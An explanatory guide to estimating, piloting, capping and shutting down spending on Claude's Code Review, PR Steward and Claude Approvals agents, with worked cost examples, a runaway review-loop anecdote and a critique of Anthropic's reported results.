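The timing of reviews affects the cost here far more than the uncertainty about the price does. Going from one review to four adds $12,000 a month at $20 each, while paying $25 instead of $15 per review adds only $2,000 a month to the cost of single reviews.

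If 20 developers opened those 200 pull requests, reviewing each pull request once would cost $200 per developer, and reviewing each four times would cost $800. Anthropic says Claude Code itself costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer a month across its enterprise customers, so even one review per pull request could roughly double what such a company spends on Claude for coding.

Once the team knows the average cost of PR Steward's work on a pull request, it can estimate the total by multiplying that average by the number of pull requests PR Steward works on. For classifiers, the team can count the answers. A policy that runs two classifiers four times on each of 200 pull requests a month needs 1,600 answers. Each answer should cost much less than a full review.

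### Replacing the assumed price with a pilot

On its product page, Anthropic advises customers to connect one repository, set a monthly spending limit and check the average cost per review before adding more repositories. The average appears beside each repository in the table where the Owner chooses when reviews run.

Suppose the online shop runs Code Review on its storefront repository for a month. The repository gets 40 pull requests and 56 reviews, because developers asked for a second review 16 times. The reviews cost $784, or $14 each. The shop can now replace two guesses in the formula, using $14 per review instead of $20 and 1.4 reviews per pull request instead of one. If all its repositories together get 200 pull requests a month, its new estimate is 200 × 1.4 × $14, or $3,920.

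That is close to the original $4,000 only because the two errors nearly cancel out. If developers later ask for fewer second reviews, the shop will know how much it can save.

A pilot average applies to other repositories only if their changes are similar. Large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper read, according to Anthropic's March post, so a payments system with long pull requests could cost more per review than the storefront. One very large pull request can also distort a short pilot's average. Running a second pilot in a different kind of repository would be safer than extending the first by another month.

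Owners can also follow spending on the Code Review analytics page. Anthropic describes some limits on its figures:

- The cost card shows an amount only for the current month, so someone should write the total down before the month ends.
- The costs for each repository use list prices, before any discounts or credits.
- Those costs cover only reviews that Claude posted on a pull request, so they may leave out a review that failed partway.

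Because the page uses list prices, a company that pays for its pilot with promotional credits can still see an estimate of what the reviews would cost without them. Only the bill reliably shows what the company owes.

To measure what PR Steward costs, the shop should leave it off for the first month and turn it on for the second. The increase in the bill then includes both the fixes and any reviews that they start. Turning on both agents at once would make it harder to tell which one is expensive.

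### Setting a monthly limit

An Owner sets the spending limit for Code Review on the usage page of Claude's admin settings, where Code Review is listed as a separate service. When the organization reaches the limit or runs out of usage credits, Code Review skips the review and posts one comment on the pull request.

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's instructions, reviews resume at the start of the next billing period, or as soon as an administrator raises the limit. Developers may need to request reviews for pull requests that Code Review skipped in the meantime.

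A limit that is too low can also cause problems, because a skipped review doesn't block a merge. If the shop budgets $5,000 for single reviews but someone switches every repository to reviews after each push, at $16,000 a month, spending would reach the limit in about nine days. For the rest of the month, developers could merge code without a review from Claude, and those used to getting one may not notice the comment.

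Skipped reviews can be more disruptive if an approval policy lets Claude approve a change only after Code Review passes. A skipped review presumably leaves that condition unmet, so a person has to approve the change instead. This is safer, but the team will probably wait longer for approvals near the end of an expensive month.

| Agent | Limit to use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Code Review | Its own monthly limit | Changes merge without a review after the limit |
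| PR Steward | Its own limit if the usage page lists one; otherwise the organization's overall limit | Automatic fixes use up money meant for other work |
| Claude Approvals | Probably the overall limit for classifiers, and Code Review's limit for reviews | Classifiers keep running after reviews have stopped |

It is unclear whether PR Steward has a separate spending limit. The product page mentions one in its advice on Code Review but not in its advice on PR Steward. An Owner should look for a PR Steward entry on the usage page before letting it start automatically. If there is no entry, manual mode is the better safeguard.

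It is also unclear whether Claude Approvals has its own spending cap. It has no base charge, so the risk is small for a policy without classifiers or a Code Review condition. A team that uses either should ask Anthropic which limit applies and start with one classifier.

An overall limit needs more care than a limit on one agent because it may also stop developers' other work with Claude. An overall limit matters most for Enterprise customers who pay by monthly invoice.

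A sensible first limit for Code Review is about 25% above the estimate. For the company with 200 single reviews at $20 each, that would be $5,000, which leaves room for 50 extra reviews. When someone asks for a higher limit, Anthropic's training material on managing spending advises looking into the reason before agreeing. The team may have merged more code than usual, or reviews may have started running on every push in one repository.

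### A review loop that cost 1.5 million yen

gogotanaka, in *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude*, describes losing that amount to an endless loop between Code Review and AI agents. At 150 yen to the dollar, it comes to $10,000, or the price of 500 reviews at $20 each.

PR Steward does not appear in the account, but it could get into the same cycle when Code Review runs after every push. Each fix and each review looks reasonable by itself, so nobody gets an error message.

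The developer noticed the loss because the company posted its credit card transactions to a shared chat channel. gogotanaka recommends doing the same, setting an overall monthly spending limit and one for Code Review, and running reviews once instead of on every push.

Reviewing each pull request only once is the best way to prevent a loop, whereas a spending limit stops a loop only after the money is spent. Developers should also avoid commenting `@claude review always` on a pull request that an agent is fixing.

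An Owner can check for a loop by looking for a pull request with far more reviews than usual. If one has 20 reviews and its latest commits all come from an agent, someone should stop the agent on that pull request and read the findings. The agent may be trying to satisfy two conflicting rules, in which case more attempts won't help.

### Turning the agents off

Turning off usage credits reportedly does not stop agents that are already on from adding charges. This is different from running out of credits, which does make Code Review skip reviews. An organization that wants to stop spending should therefore turn off the agents themselves, in this order:

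1. **Claude Approvals.** The GitHub administrator removes its required check, and an Owner then turns the agent off. This should stop the classifiers and any reviews that the approval policy starts.
2. **PR Steward.** Turning it off stops new fixes, and with them the pushes that can start more reviews. Developers have to finish any incomplete fixes themselves.
3. **Code Review.** An Owner can turn it off for each repository from the menu beside it in the repositories table.

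Turning off Code Review first would leave the other two agents running without it. PR Steward could keep working on failed tests, and a policy that depends on Code Review could leave pull requests waiting. But if the problem is a loop of reviews, an Owner can first lower the Code Review limit or switch the affected repository to Manual to reduce spending during the shutdown.

The team also needs to replace any protection the approval policy provided. Without the Claude Approvals check, the shop's billing changes would need only one colleague's approval, so the administrator should raise GitHub's own requirement to two, at least for the billing repository or until the agent is back on.

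After the shutdown, someone should check the usage page for a few days, because work that was already running may still add a charge. The shutdown also doesn't stop developers' own `/ship` and `/code-review` sessions. If charges from the agents continue, the GitHub administrator can suspend the Claude GitHub App, which removes its access to the company's repositories. This is a last resort because it also cuts off other Claude features that use the App.

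A company that only wants to spend less can instead keep Code Review on request for payments and logins, and turn off the two beta agents.

### The $10,000 launch credit

Anthropic is offering eligible Enterprise organizations at least $10,000 in Claude Ship credits. They must claim the credits by 15 January 2027 and use them within 30 days of claiming.

At $20 a review, the $10,000 credit pays for 500 reviews. The company with 200 pull requests a month would spend only $4,000 if it reviewed each one once, leaving $6,000 for PR Steward or for trying Deep reviews. Reviewing each one four times would use up the credit in about 19 days, and the company would then owe about $6,000 for the rest of the month.

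An organization that claims the credit on 5 December has until about 4 January to use it and loses part of that time to the holidays, while one that claims on 11 January has until about 10 February. It makes sense to connect GitHub, write `REVIEW.md` and run a few test reviews in December, then claim the credit in the second week of January. Waiting until the last day to claim is risky if the organization still has to find out whether it is eligible.

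The main doubt about eligibility is whether companies with data residency qualify. In October, claudenews reported that they were excluded from an earlier, separate Code Review offer worth $50,000. The launch post for Claude Ship links its terms to a help article on free Code Review credits for Enterprise customers, so the two offers may share some rules. It is safer for a company with data residency to assume it won't get the credit unless Anthropic confirms it will.

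Anthropic's general terms for promotional credits say that an offer may cover only certain products, features or seats. Those terms may not govern this promotion, but they suggest what to ask before claiming:

- Does the organization qualify, and for how much?
- Do the credits cover all three agents, including classifiers?
- Can an organization that used the October offer claim again?
- Does spending paid for with credits count toward the monthly limits?
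- Do the agents stop when the credits run out, or does the organization start paying?

It is safest to assume that the organization starts paying when the credit ends. The agents are part of the repository's settings, and there is nothing in the offer about them turning off automatically. Before claiming the credit, an Owner should set a monthly limit that the company could afford without it, and add the expiry date to the calendar of someone who can change the settings.

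The credit is large enough for a good trial, but it also encourages a team to choose expensive settings. If the shop runs Deep reviews after every push for 30 days, it will learn little about whether Standard reviews would have been enough. The trial will be more useful if the shop tests the settings it would pay for the following month.

### What Anthropic's own results can show

Anthropic's figures make a reasonable case for trying Code Review, but they do not show how much of the improvement it caused.

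The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, or 38 more in every 100. If each review cost $20, reviewing 100 pull requests would cost $2,000, or about $53 for each additional one with a substantive comment. That would be good value if a typical comment prevented an hour of repairs.

The figure's weakness is that it counts comments, not the bugs customers pay to prevent. It presumably includes comments from Code Review itself, so frequent comments from the tool would raise the share even if developers learned little from them. Some comments may also cover problems that tests or colleagues would have caught anyway.

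Anthropic also reported an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, compared with 0.5 on those with fewer than 50. Even if reviewing a small change cost only $10, each issue would cost $20 to find, while a $50 review of a large change would find issues for less than $7 each. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that a team with a tight budget should spend it on large changes first.

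However, size alone is a poor guide to which changes need review. In the same post, Anthropic describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. Code Review caught it before the merge, and the engineer later said they would have missed it. A better rule would be to review all large changes and every change to important code, such as logins and payments.

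The Claude Code team's results are more relevant to customers. The share of changes that the team reverted (undid) fell by more than 40% between June and September, but the total number of reverts may still have risen because the team merged more than twice as many pull requests. For example, if the team had reverted 50 of 1,000 changes before and 60 of 2,000 afterwards, the share would have fallen from 5% to 3% even though the number of reverts rose.

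Without a control group of similar changes that Claude did not review, readers cannot separate the effect of Code Review from that of everything else the team did. According to Wang, Claude tests most changes before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reads the diff. The team may also have become better at using these tools over the summer, or started splitting its work into smaller changes, which are less likely to need reverting.

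Counting reverts also misses some mistakes. According to Wang, the Claude Code team can turn off a faulty feature with a flag (a switch in the software) or repair it with a new change. If the team used those methods more often in September than in June, the share of reverts would fall even if the code had as many bugs. A figure for incidents would strengthen the evidence.

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all of its own pull requests, but it does not have to pay list prices, so its practice is weak evidence that a customer should do the same at $20 a review.

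### Independent tests and a team's own comparison

A benchmark can show how well different tools find bugs in the same code. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) is an open benchmark for AI code review that uses representative pull requests from GitHub. It takes its list of correct findings from several sources, which should make the scores depend less on any one reviewer's opinion.

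GitHub published the benchmark and sells a competing reviewer, Copilot, so it has an interest in the results. The benchmark is open, so others can examine how it works. Anyone comparing scores should check which version of each tool the testers used and, for Code Review, which level. A high score would show that a tool finds known problems, but the team would still need to learn whether the tool finds enough problems in the team's own code to justify the price.

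A team can run a fairer test than comparing one month with the next. The shop could set the storefront to Manual and request reviews only for even-numbered pull requests. Since nobody would be picking the riskier changes for review, the reviewed and unreviewed groups should be similar. With 40 pull requests a month, this would need about 20 reviews, or $400 at $20 each.

At this scale, counting the real bugs that Code Review found and a colleague missed would be more useful than counting reverts. If one change in 20 normally needs reverting, each group would have about one revert a month, and the difference between them would be mostly luck. For a fair bug count, the colleague should finish reading the change before looking at Claude's findings.

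The analytics page's count of resolved comments is a weaker substitute. It includes minor points, and Code Review automatically closes a thread only when a later review detects the fix. A repository that gets one review per pull request could have a low count even if its developers fix everything.

Suppose the shop does this for two months, spends $800 on reviews and finds four real bugs that colleagues had missed. That is $200 per bug, plus the time developers spent on incorrect findings. This is cheap if one of the bugs would have charged customers the wrong tax, but expensive if all four were broken links on a page few people visit.
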